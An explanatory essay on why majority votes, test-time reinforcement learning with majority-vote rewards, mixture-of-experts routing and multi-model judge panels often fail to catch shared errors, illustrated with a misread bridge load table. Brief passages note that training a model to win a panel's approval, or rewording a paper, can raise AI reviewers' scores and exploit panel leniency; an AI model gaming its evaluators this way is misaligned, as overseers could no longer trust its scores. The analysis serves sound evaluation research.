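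Voting does little when a model's samples are nearly all right or nearly all wrong on most questions. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) sampled GPT-4o mini on 190 of the harder MATH-500 problems and marked each sample right or wrong. A majority of 17 samples was right 63.9% of the time, and a single sample 64.1%. An ordinary vote counts each distinct answer separately, which gives scattered errors less weight, so it might have scored higher.

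### Longer reasoning makes errors rarer and more alike

Many current models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi's experiment, which found that reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to match each other, also measured how often models were wrong and how this affected voting. It covered 74,944 samples from eight models on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. The main comparison ran two Qwen3 models, each with its reasoning mode on and off.

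For the smaller Qwen3 model on MATH-500, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% without reasoning to 51% with it. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning when Althoubi looked only at problems on which both modes had made at least two errors. This held in all nine comparisons that had enough data, so the rise was not merely because reasoning left only the harder problems unsolved.

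Reasoning also reduced the share of problems where such errors could matter, those on which fewer than half the samples were right, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. These opposing effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, moving from one sample to a vote among eight closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy, whether or not the models reasoned.

On the problems where most samples were wrong, the vote still produced the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference is consistent with uniform errors being harder to outvote, but it could be due to chance. Reasoning is still clearly worth having, since it prevents more errors than it makes uniform. For the engineer, it would make a misreading of the load table less likely, but a second sample would also be less likely to reveal one.

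Althoubi also tested whether giving more weight to confident samples would help. Weighting did not significantly outperform a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark.

### When the samples are verdicts

A vote can also combine several checks of an existing answer. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) gave models worked solutions to simple linear equations and asked whether the final answer was correct, whether every step was valid, and where the first error was. Half of the solutions took unusual but legitimate steps, such as doubling both sides. On these, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, judged the final answer correctly 76.30% of the time in a single run, but only 32.04% of the time with a vote among seven samples.

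Mazdarani and Toxtli attribute such declines to models consistently mistaking unfamiliar steps for errors, so that voting only makes the wrong verdict more stable. This probably explains part of the fall, but it cannot explain all of it. The single run always took the most probable token, whereas the seven samples used a temperature of 0.3. Whenever the vote was wrong, at most three of the seven replies were right. Even if all seven were right whenever the vote was right, only about 61% of the individual replies could have been right overall. The sampled replies were therefore considerably less accurate than the single run even before the vote. The study also marked malformed replies as wrong, which may have contributed.

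The combined verdicts were also inconsistent with one another, because the researchers held a separate vote on each of the three questions. Of the unusual solutions that were entirely valid, 95.83% were correctly voted free of faulty steps, but only 18.61% were voted valid.

In the same study, Qwen3-14B, after training on the task, located the first error in unusual solutions 44.91% of the time in a single run and 81.67% of the time with a vote. The change in temperature complicates this comparison too. Still, the result fits the theory, since training can replace a consistent misunderstanding with occasional slips, which a vote can remove.

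### The majority answer as a training reward

So far the vote has only selected an answer. It can also serve as a reward, which allows developers to train a model on questions whose answers nobody has supplied. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, developed the best-known version, called test-time reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 64 responses to a question.
2. Treat the most common answer as if it were the correct one.
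3. Choose 32 of the responses for training, and give each a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it does not.
4. Adjust the model to make the rewarded responses more likely, and repeat.

The gains were large in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. The models trained on the test questions without the answers, and their accuracy came close to what the same training achieved with the correct answers. Results were weaker on GPQA Diamond, where the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, although the larger Qwen2.5-32B rose from 33.2% to 37.7%.

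Trained models could also outperform the majority vote of the original model. This would be impossible if training on each question only made that question's most common answer more frequent. In the mixed test above, such training would end at 0.50, the score of an unlimited vote. Training on one question must therefore improve the model's answers to others, including some that the majority originally got wrong. Zuo and colleagues observed that the vote became more accurate during training, so the labels improved as well.

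A wrong label also does less damage when errors are scattered. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and has 30% of the samples, the right answer has 20%, and other wrong answers share the remaining 50%. Those other wrong answers still correctly receive no reward.

When errors coincide, however, training reinforces them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers questions with two possible answers. Given enough samples, the majority label for such a question is wrong whenever a single sample is right less than half the time. Suppose the bridge is unsafe, but the model calls it safe in 60% of samples, and each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer. The share of samples calling it safe rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. The majority answer was already wrong before training, but three rounds reduce a single sample's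 chance of being right from 40% to 8%.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a false but popular answer earns reward and gains votes in each round. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names the failure after its worst effect, which is that the correct answer disappears from the model's samples. After an ordinary vote, a person or a better rule can still find a correct answer in the minority. The reward can remove that answer because it discards every answer outside the majority regardless of quality, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

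Researchers have proposed several remedies. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels to narrow the candidate answers. This should help when the samples are divided, but an error that nearly all of them share can still pass a strict threshold. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks answers with external tools, which can shift the consensus away from a popular mistake. This addresses shared errors more directly because the tools' evidence comes from outside the model's own distribution of answers.

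### What a sample would need in order to challenge the majority

Suppose one sample reads the table correctly and concludes that the bridge is unsafe, while ten others call it safe. The dissenting sample contains the right answer and perhaps the reason for it, but the procedure uses only its vote. A single vote seldom changes the result. In Shu's main experiment, only 59 of 570 seven-sample panels were decided by one vote. In the other 511, changing any one sample from wrong to right, or the reverse, would not have changed the result.

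A sample that disagrees with the most common answer usually contains no sign of doubt that might reveal the disagreement. Bahuguna found that in such samples from Qwen, the chosen letter was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next-best letter. The reasoning had already settled the answer by the time the model gave its letter. Among samples of the same question, the size of the gap in probability did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

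To challenge the majority answer, a sample would need access to that answer and the reasoning behind it. It could then check the reasoning against the file and find where 40 tonnes per lane became 40 tonnes for the whole bridge. Showing samples one another's answers can provide this information, but it does not give any of them a reason to look for the mistake.

Training would also have to reward samples for successful objections to the majority. Rewarding agreement with the majority discourages such objections, since a sample that is alone in being right gets no reward. Finally, something other than a count would have to decide the outcome, because a vote gives a response that quotes the words "per lane" the same weight as one that overlooks them.

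## Routing inside mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer combines intermediate results within a model, whereas averages and votes combine finished outputs. Its experts are parts of a single network that developers train as a whole. Developers use this design because a network that uses only some of its parts for each token can grow much larger without becoming proportionally slower. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes the design as the dominant choice for scaling up language models.

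### One token's passage through a layer

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and higher scores become higher probabilities.

In an ordinary layer, part of the update comes from a step called attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The rest comes from a subnetwork that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that one subnetwork with many and handles a token x in four steps:

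1. The router multiplies x by a table of learned numbers, which gives one score per expert.
2. It keeps the few experts with the highest scores.
3. It converts their scores into positive weights gᵢ. One common way is to raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total.
4. Each selected expert computes its own update Eᵢ(x) from the same x, and the layer adds these updates together in proportion to their weights.

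The output of the layer is therefore

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

Suppose the router keeps expert A with a score of 2.00 and expert B with a score of 1.15. Since e^2.00 is about 7.39 and e^1.15 is about 3.16, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The model in the bridge example is about to write its verdict. Expert A's update adds 5 to the score of the word "safe", and expert B's subtracts 2. Together they contribute

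0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−2) = 3.5 − 0.6 = 2.9

If both experts had added 2.9, the result would have been the same. The next layer receives only the sum, so later computation cannot depend on whether the experts agreed or conflicted over this word. By contrast, an ensemble keeps its members' outputs, so a developer can calculate their spread.

The example is simplified. An update contains thousands of numbers, and A and B may each add other information to it that later layers can still use. Researchers who record a model's internal activity can also estimate how much each component raised or lowered a particular word's score, as Herbst and colleagues do, but the model doesn't use these estimates when it answers.

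Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows the current scale. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports 2.8 trillion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), of which 104 billion are active for any one token. The model card from Kimi lists 896 experts, of which the router selects 16 for each token, and two shared experts that process every token. All but one of the model's 93 layers have such a set of experts, so a token passes through 1,472 selected experts out of more than 82,000. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists fewer experts per layer for earlier models, with 128 for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2.

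### Keeping every expert in use

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) attributes this partly to the router learning only through the weights of the experts it selects. An expert that is not selected gets no training on the token, and the router gets no evidence that this expert would have done better. The favoured experts improve and receive more tokens, while the others remain undertrained.

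Load balancing counteracts this. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, give the standard penalty, which developers add to the training error:

α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

In the penalty αN Σ fᵢPᵢ, N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four equally used experts, the part after α is 4 × (4 × 0.25²) = 1. If one expert receives 70% of the tokens and the others 10% each, and the probabilities match these shares, it rises to 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08. Training lowers the penalty by making the router less likely to choose the overused expert.

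Other models avoid the penalty by giving each expert an adjustable bias bᵢ, which the router adds to the expert's score when it selects experts but leaves out of the weights. After each training step, the program updates the bias by the rule

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(1/N − ℓᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is the expert's share of all selections and 1/N is its fair share. An underused expert's bias rises by the fixed amount u, and an overused expert's bias falls by the same amount.

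The fixed step can destabilize training. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* describes early training runs at the US company Arcee AI, whose model selects four of 256 experts for each token. The rule corrected a slightly overloaded expert as strongly as a massively overloaded one, so the loads kept oscillating. Some experts fell out of use, and the model stopped improving. Arcee switched to corrections that depend on the size of the imbalance and smoothed them over time. Training then became stable, but the company had introduced five other stabilizing measures at the same time, so the new rule may not be the only reason. According to *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the Kimi team computes each bias directly from the distribution of routing margins, so it doesn't need to approach a balance in small steps.

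All these rules are based on token counts. They increase an expert's share of tokens when it has received too few, whether or not the other experts' outputs were right, so balancing does not reward one expert for another's mistakes.

A mixture-of-experts model can also work without careful routing. Gu and colleagues trained a small model whose router kept its random starting values throughout training. It averaged 45.1% on eight tests, compared with 47.5% for the same design with a trained router. The model with the random router was clearly worse at predicting ordinary text, and three of the tests offer only two possible answers, which compresses differences in the scores. Still, the model could hardly have worked if each token had to reach the one right specialist.

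### What the experts competed for in 1991

The competition among the experts of Jacobs and Jordan follows a scheme from *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), in which Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues wanted separate networks to take over different training cases. Learning one kind of case would then not disturb what another network had learned. Earlier systems of this kind had blended the experts' outputs and measured the error of the blend:

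E = ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖²

Here d is the desired output, oᵢ is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is the share that expert receives from a gating network, the forerunner of today's router. To reduce this error, each expert has to cancel whatever error the others leave. Jacobs and colleagues wrote that this makes the experts "cooperate nicely" but tends to involve many of them in every case. They proposed an average of the experts' separate errors instead, which encourages the experts "to compete rather than cooperate":

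E = Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖²

Each expert now has to produce the whole answer alone. Suppose the desired output is 10, and two experts with equal shares output 8 and 14. Their blend is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The average of their separate squared errors is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10. The difference of 9 is the spread in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, so the change stopped rewarding experts for offsetting one another's errors.

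For their simulations, Jacobs and colleagues used a logarithmic version that performed better:

E = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

The table gives the direction and relative size of the correction that each expert's output receives in the example.

| Error function | Expert at 8 | Expert at 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the blend | −1 | −1 |
| Average of separate errors | +2 | −4 |
| Logarithmic version | +2.00 | −0.01 |

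Training on the blended error pushes the expert at 8 further from 10, because the blend is too high. Training on separate errors moves both experts toward 10 but corrects the worse one faster. The logarithmic version gives almost all the correction to the closer expert, as in the system of Jacobs and Jordan. Meanwhile, the gating network learns to give a larger share to any expert that does better than average on the case, so the share rises for the expert at 8 and falls for the expert at 14.

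An expert's share rises when the others do badly, which is the closest this system comes to opposition. But under both competitive functions, each correction moves an expert toward the desired output, and none changes an expert in order to make another's error larger or easier to notice. The training data supply the right answer, so no expert has to persuade a judge. After training, the gating network assigns shares from the input alone, without comparing the experts' answers.

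Jacobs and colleagues tested the system on four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two frequencies measured from each recording. In one run, a single expert learned to separate one pair of similar vowels, and two others learned to separate the other pair. The mixtures and ordinary networks both reached 90% accuracy on new speakers, but the mixtures needed only about half as many passes through the data. In every run, all but two or three experts ended up with almost no share. This was harmless here and even simplified the result, but in a large model, load balancing is meant to prevent such waste.

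*Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) extended the test to ten vowels. With only the two frequencies as input, the mixture misclassified 15.1% of the vowels of new speakers, compared with 23.3% for a single network. In another version, the experts received the frequencies, while the gating network received the speaker's identity instead. The gating network divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children, a sensible grouping that nobody had specified.

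Modern layers still use the terms introduced in 1991, but they don't use the same error function. They add up the selected experts' outputs, and training scores the whole network's prediction, which is closer to the blended error that Jacobs and colleagues abandoned. When Gu and colleagues varied the number of experts per token in a small model, two worked best. They suggest that one expert does the main computation while the other supplies "residual corrections". Both experts start from the same x and neither receives the other's output, so these corrections are not criticism of what the first expert produced. If the suggestion is right, training has shaped one expert to fill in what the other usually leaves out.

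### What experts learn to do

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found little sign that mixture-of-experts models use one expert for biology and another for law. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine areas, ran the questions through three models, and listed the experts with the highest average weight in each area. To compare two areas, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. The overall figure was about 0.87 in each model. Two lists of eight experts with seven in common would score 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of areas must have shared nearly all their leading experts. Wang and colleagues call these shared experts a "Standing Committee". They seemed to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while other experts dealt with knowledge of particular subjects.

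Herbst and colleagues found narrower specialization. Many of the several hundred experts they studied performed specific operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. One language model labeled each expert based on passages where it was highly active, and another tested the labels on new text. The researchers could not rely only on which tokens the router sent to an expert, because a selected expert may still add almost nothing to the result.

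Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found in *RouterInterp* that no single description fits an expert. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable features, and identified the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. They then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had one coherent specialty, its features would all fall into one group, while 20 features assigned at random would cover about 16.6 groups. The average was 10.8 groups for OLMoE, a small open model, and 11.3 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each expert therefore tended to have some coherence but serve many unrelated functions.

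Load balancing may contribute to this. Lasy and colleagues point out that a small batch of training text covers only a few subjects, so spreading its tokens evenly forces text on the same subject onto many different experts. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the balancing penalty works against the network's natural organization, but they think that organization is a busy central group of experts, and that the penalty wastes computation on experts outside it.

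All three studies included OLMoE, so their disagreement probably comes more from differences in measurement than from differences in models. Wang and colleagues averaged weights over a whole subject area, which favours experts that are in constant use. By default, they also recorded the weights at the last token of each question, where multiple-choice questions about law and chemistry may look much alike. Herbst and colleagues examined the text on which an expert was most active, while Lasy and colleagues examined whatever helped predict its selection. An expert with one main function and many minor ones could fit both descriptions.

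Researchers still disagree about whether a single label can adequately describe an expert, and much of the routing is still unexplained. When a language model used the multi-part explanations from *RouterInterp* to predict which tokens would go to an expert in gpt-oss-20b, it scored 0.49. It scored only 0.30 with explanations based on token statistics.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They examined individual neurons, the small units that make up each expert, in six models and picked out the 6.25% that contributed most to each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind, such as medical questions, shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared only 15 to 24%. Most experts contained important neurons for several subjects, but those with an unusually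 large number for one subject also received more of that subject's tokens. The models therefore do specialize by subject, but the neurons for a subject are not grouped neatly into separate experts.

Zhou and colleagues also found that open-ended and multiple-choice texts of the same kind shared only about 35% of their leading neurons, about half as many as two samples in the same format. This is a reason for caution about the overlap of 0.87, which comes from a test that used only multiple-choice questions.

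Specialization also appears in the route a token takes through successive layers. A model with 16 experts in each of 24 layers has about 10²⁹ possible routes, counting only the top expert in each layer. Gu and colleagues found that tokens cluster on a small fraction of these routes, with some common routes handling mostly punctuation and others handling names or verbs such as "said". A model restricted to the 500 routes that were most common early in training scored as well as an unrestricted one.

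These findings describe a division of labour and are not evidence of opposition. An expert that closes brackets and one that processes legal terms do different work, and neither checks the other's. Even if an expert regularly lowered the score of a word that others had raised, that alone would not show that it opposes them, because this behaviour could be what makes the network's predictions accurate. To identify an opponent, researchers would have to examine what training rewards, and records of which tokens go to which expert do not contain that information.

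### Why no expert can contest the answer

In a standard model, the experts all learn from the same training signal. At first this is the probability the network gives to the actual next token, and later it may be a judge's score for the complete answer. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts the answer "safe". Training then makes that answer more likely by changing both experts in the earlier example. Expert A learns to add more to the score of "safe", and expert B, which had subtracted 2, learns to subtract less. The router also learns to give A more weight because A contributed more to the rewarded word, so B loses influence even though it happened to push the score in the right direction.

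No expert receives the finished conclusion as a claim to assess. While the model is choosing the word "safe", there is no conclusion yet. Once the model has written the word, experts help process it like any other token, but only to predict what comes next, and they cannot withdraw it. The model as a whole may then write that the table gives the load "per lane" and reverse its conclusion. A model with ordinary layers can do the same, so the division into experts does not explain the correction.

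Experts in later layers receive the combined output of the earlier ones, and some may well learn to correct common errors, since this would improve the network's predictions. But this self-correction could develop only for errors that training penalized. If the layout of the load table causes an error that training never exposed, the later experts have no separate training objective that would lead them to detect it.

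An expert also cannot reject an answer outright, because it can only add to the sum or subtract from it. With a weight of 0.3, expert B would have to subtract about 11.7 from the score of "safe" to cancel the 3.5 points from expert A. That subtraction would have the same effect whether it came from a well-founded objection or a malfunction, because the sum does not include reasons.

### Idle experts are not backups

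Sparse routing does not provide redundancy either. For each token, 880 of the 896 routed experts in a layer of Kimi K3 contribute nothing. If a selected expert produces a bad update, no idle expert replaces it, because the router chooses before any expert runs and does not check the results.

The 16 selected experts process the same token, but each supplies part of one update, whereas each member of an ensemble supplies a complete estimate. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, a small model with 16 experts per layer had an average accuracy of 49.99% when it used two experts for each token, but only about 45.7% when it used one or all 16. If each expert had supplied a separate estimate of equal quality, using more of them would not have increased the expected error.

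Large networks do have some spare capacity. Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons in the experts of six models, choosing those that contributed least, and the models kept 91 to 98% of their original performance on average. In another test, disabling the most important neurons for a subject showed that the models relied on them. Developers can use this spare capacity to make a model smaller, but it does not give the engineer a second reading of the load table, which would take another sample or another model.

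### What would turn an expert into an opponent

The most literal way to create opposition inside a layer would be to reverse the training signal for one expert, rewarding it whenever the network's prediction was wrong. This expert would learn to lower the score of the correct word. Since its output goes directly into the sum, it would cause errors instead of exposing them. The router, still training for accuracy, would learn to send tokens elsewhere. Load balancing would then push tokens back toward the expert because it was underused.

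The experiment would fail because the expert's output would contribute to the answer it was supposed to attack. A working opponent has to be separate from that answer. It would need to receive the finished answer, be rewarded when that answer is rejected, and send its objection to a judge instead of having it added to the other experts' outputs. A dissenting sample in a vote would need the same kind of separation.

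A component that meets these conditions is a second model, or a copy of the first with different training, rather than an expert in a layer. It may well contain mixture-of-experts layers of its own, since the way a network divides its computation does not determine what its training rewards. One copy of Kimi K3 could be trained to write the verdict on the bridge and another rewarded for arguing against it, and both would still have 896 experts in each layer.

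## Majority votes across different models

Repeated samples from one model share its consistent mistakes, so an obvious remedy is to take a majority vote across models from different developers. The models can either all answer the question or all judge an existing answer.

A panel of different models looks more like scrutiny than resampling one model does. Its members come from competing companies, which trained them with different methods and on partly different text. If one model misreads 40 tonnes per lane as the load on the whole bridge, there is some reason to hope eight others will not. Patients and journal editors seek second opinions for the same reason. But this argument depends on the members erring independently, and on independence being enough to expose a bad answer.

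### The effective number of votes

The variance formula for averages also shows how much independent information a panel contains. Record each member's result on a question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let r be the average correlation between two members' records. If all n members have the same variance s², the variance of their average is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m fully independent members it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

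effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For nine members and a correlation of 0.44, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9/4.52, or about 2. Errors do not have to coincide very often to produce such a correlation. If two models each err on 30% of questions, they both err on about 18% of questions when their errors have a correlation of 0.44, compared with 9% when their errors are independent.

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.44 |
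|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 5 | 2.3 |

However many members join, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

### How much the errors of different models overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, they were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes, which corresponds to the correlation of 0.44 in the example above.

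The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. They voted unanimously on 319 pairs, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the simulation's.

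Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair, because nobody could have known in advance which judge would be best. It was Qwen3-32B on this test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a similar one. A developer who picked one of the nine at random would have scored 67.5% on average, so the panel gave some protection against a poor choice. Some of the errors may also be defensible readings of sentences that the annotators disagreed about. This cannot fully explain the panel's performance, since the result on RewardBench was no better.

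Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer judges and found that choosing them from different companies barely helped. On RewardBench, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. For a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes.

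This trio still had the most accurate majority of the panels compared, at 93.3%. Its members were right about 92% of the time, and the majority vote of three independent judges that accurate would have been right about 98% of the time. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of paired responses, the trio's majority scored 68%, slightly below its members' average of 71%.

The most independent panel combined six leading models with five small open ones. The two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07, and the 11 judges were worth 3.83 votes. Their majority scored 91.5%, less than the trio's, because the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number of votes measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority will be. It can even mislead about reliability, because when errors are concentrated in a few members,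 the average correlation may fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

People assemble informal panels too, by putting the same question to several chatbots. The Russian magazine Эксперт, in *Можно ли доверять нейросетям в вопросах здоровья*, describes a test of this habit at HSE University in St Petersburg, where researchers asked ten models to class 108 health claims as true, false or disputed. The three strongest models agreed on 90 claims, but 28 of those verdicts contradicted the medical experts. In 26 of the 28, the models called a claim disputed when the experts considered it settled. For instance, the experts rejected the claim that a rosehip decoction raises blood sugar, but the models called it disputed on the grounds that someone might drink the decoction with sugar or honey.

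In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models answered questions themselves instead of judging answers. Their majority vote still did worse than the best single model, getting 257 of 305 questions right compared with 276. The models' tendency to choose the same wrong option contributed to this, and their uneven ability probably did too. The weakest model was only 57.7% accurate, and a plain vote gives it as much influence as the strongest.

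At least one model was right on 300 of the questions (98.4%), so on 43 of them the vote discarded a correct answer. The 98.4% figure alone is weak evidence that any model knew the answer, or that a better voting rule could find it, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

The benchmark's other 737 questions required written answers, which a program cannot simply match and count. No model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on these questions.

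### When a panel does better than a trained scorer

The results are much better when the members solve problems whose wrong answers can differ. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared several ways of choosing among them, including self-consistency and a "jury" of four models from different families. Each jury member solved the problem once, without seeing the 12 solutions or the other members' work, and their most common answer determined the choice.

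On 674 olympiad mathematics problems, the jury raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6%. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, it raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%, a gain of only six problems. A model that scored its own solutions did worse than self-consistency on five of the seven tests. Liu also compared the jury with four models trained specifically to score solutions. The jury matched the best of them on MATH-500, which resembled their training problems, and outperformed them on the science questions of GPQA.

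Simply having more votes does not explain these gains, since four different models also beat 32 samples of a single one. The method does depend on several conditions:

- The members work alone, so that none of them can copy another's mistake.
- A program can tell whether two answers match.
- The members' wrong answers are mostly different from one another.
- The right answer is among the candidates more often than self-consistency finds it.

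Liu calculates a "shared-error floor", the probability that every member gives the same wrong answer. In its simplest form it is

floor = P(all M members err) × sᴹ

where M is the number of members and s is the probability that a member, when it errs, gives the most popular wrong answer. Suppose four models all err on 20% of questions. If s is 0.3, they unanimously agree on a wrong answer on about 0.2% of questions, and if s is 0.9, on about 13%. In Liu's experiments, the measured floor was 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. A unanimous vote gives no warning of these errors.

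The formula helps reconcile Liu's results with those for judges. A judge that chooses between two responses can be wrong in only one way, so s is 1 and every error adds a vote to the same wrong verdict. As with samples of one model, a panel may therefore do better voting on the bridge's load than on the verdict.

### Nine independent readers and one hidden flaw

Suppose nine models from nine companies read the argument that the bridge is safe, and their errors are fully independent. The argument is fluent and its arithmetic is correct, but its conclusion depends on overlooking the words "per lane". Each model has a 30% chance of noticing this, and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm when a design is sound.

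The 30% figure is invented but realistic. In Hamroun's *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026), four models reviewed 200 articles from leading journals after the researchers planted one flaw in each. Detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5% across the models.

| Who decides | Flawed design rejected | Sound design rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 30% | 10% |
| A majority of the nine | 10% | 0.1% |
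| Any one of the nine | 96% | 61% |

The majority catches the flaw less often than a single reader does, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when each reader is more likely to miss the flaw than to notice it. Making the readers' errors independent does not make any reader more likely to notice the flaw. The vote only adds up the models' separate conclusions, without any further investigation. If each reader's chance of noticing rose to 70%, the same majority would reject the flawed design 90% of the time.

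The last row of the table describes pooling, in which the system keeps every reader's findings. Variety is most useful here. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. But pooling also accumulates false positives, which Litvak did not measure, so someone still has to decide which findings are right.

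Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes two ways that GitHub's coding assistant handles findings from several reviewers. In tests with a budget of $3 per review, a pair of models from different companies caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model arrangement. The cheapest version of the service puts the findings of four reviewers to a vote, so a bug that only one of them spots can disappear. The more expensive versions have an additional model check the findings instead. In one case, a reviewer warned that an app could crash if a product was missing, but a file outside the proposed change showed that the app already handled this. An additional model can check a finding independently against such evidence, which a vote count would ignore.

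An answer's wording can also change each reader's 30% chance of noticing the flaw. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper on AI reviewers, found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores that AI reviewers gave it. Training a model to win a panel's approval can have the same effect, as it did with averaged evaluators. Wording that hides the flaw lowers every reader's chance of noticing it at once, even if their remaining errors are independent.

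A panel may also be lenient as a group. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel of models decided whether AI-written reviews had detected planted errors. For one randomly chosen paper, the panel's verdicts matched a human annotator's in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel gave credit that the annotator withheld. Five cases and one annotator are not much evidence, but a model trained against such a panel could learn to exploit any leniency.

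Members of an ordinary panel get no extra reward for finding a hidden flaw. Rewarding accurate verdicts gives a model some reason to search, but the reason is weak when flaws are rare. Suppose 5% of designs are flawed. A model that approves everything is right 95% of the time. A model that searches, catching 80% of the flaws but wrongly rejecting 5% of the sound designs, is right only 94.25% of the time, so training for accuracy would favour the model that approves everything. If half of the training examples were flawed, the model that searches would be right 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the other. Rewarding accuracy can therefore encourage searching if developers have enough examples with known flaws.

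### Eight models review 1,404 papers

Peer review allows a larger test because conferences keep records of what human reviewers found in the same papers. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had panels of up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. The process ran from independent reviews through the authors' rebuttal and the reviewers' discussion to the area chair's recommendation to accept or reject.

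Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers as closely as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3 performed best. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Human reviewers share some errors too, so the panel was probably equivalent to even fewer fully independent reviewers.

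All eight reviews combined still missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, and no voting rule can recover a weakness that appears in none of the reviews. If the models had noticed weaknesses independently and equally often, each would have had to notice only 9 to 13% of them for the eight to miss so many. That seems very low for reviewers whose scores match humans' so well. More likely, all the models tend to overlook certain weaknesses. Omissions may be among them, since the seven errors that no system found in Litvak's experiment were all places where the researcher had deleted information from a paper. A reader can spot an omission only by asking what the paper should have contained.

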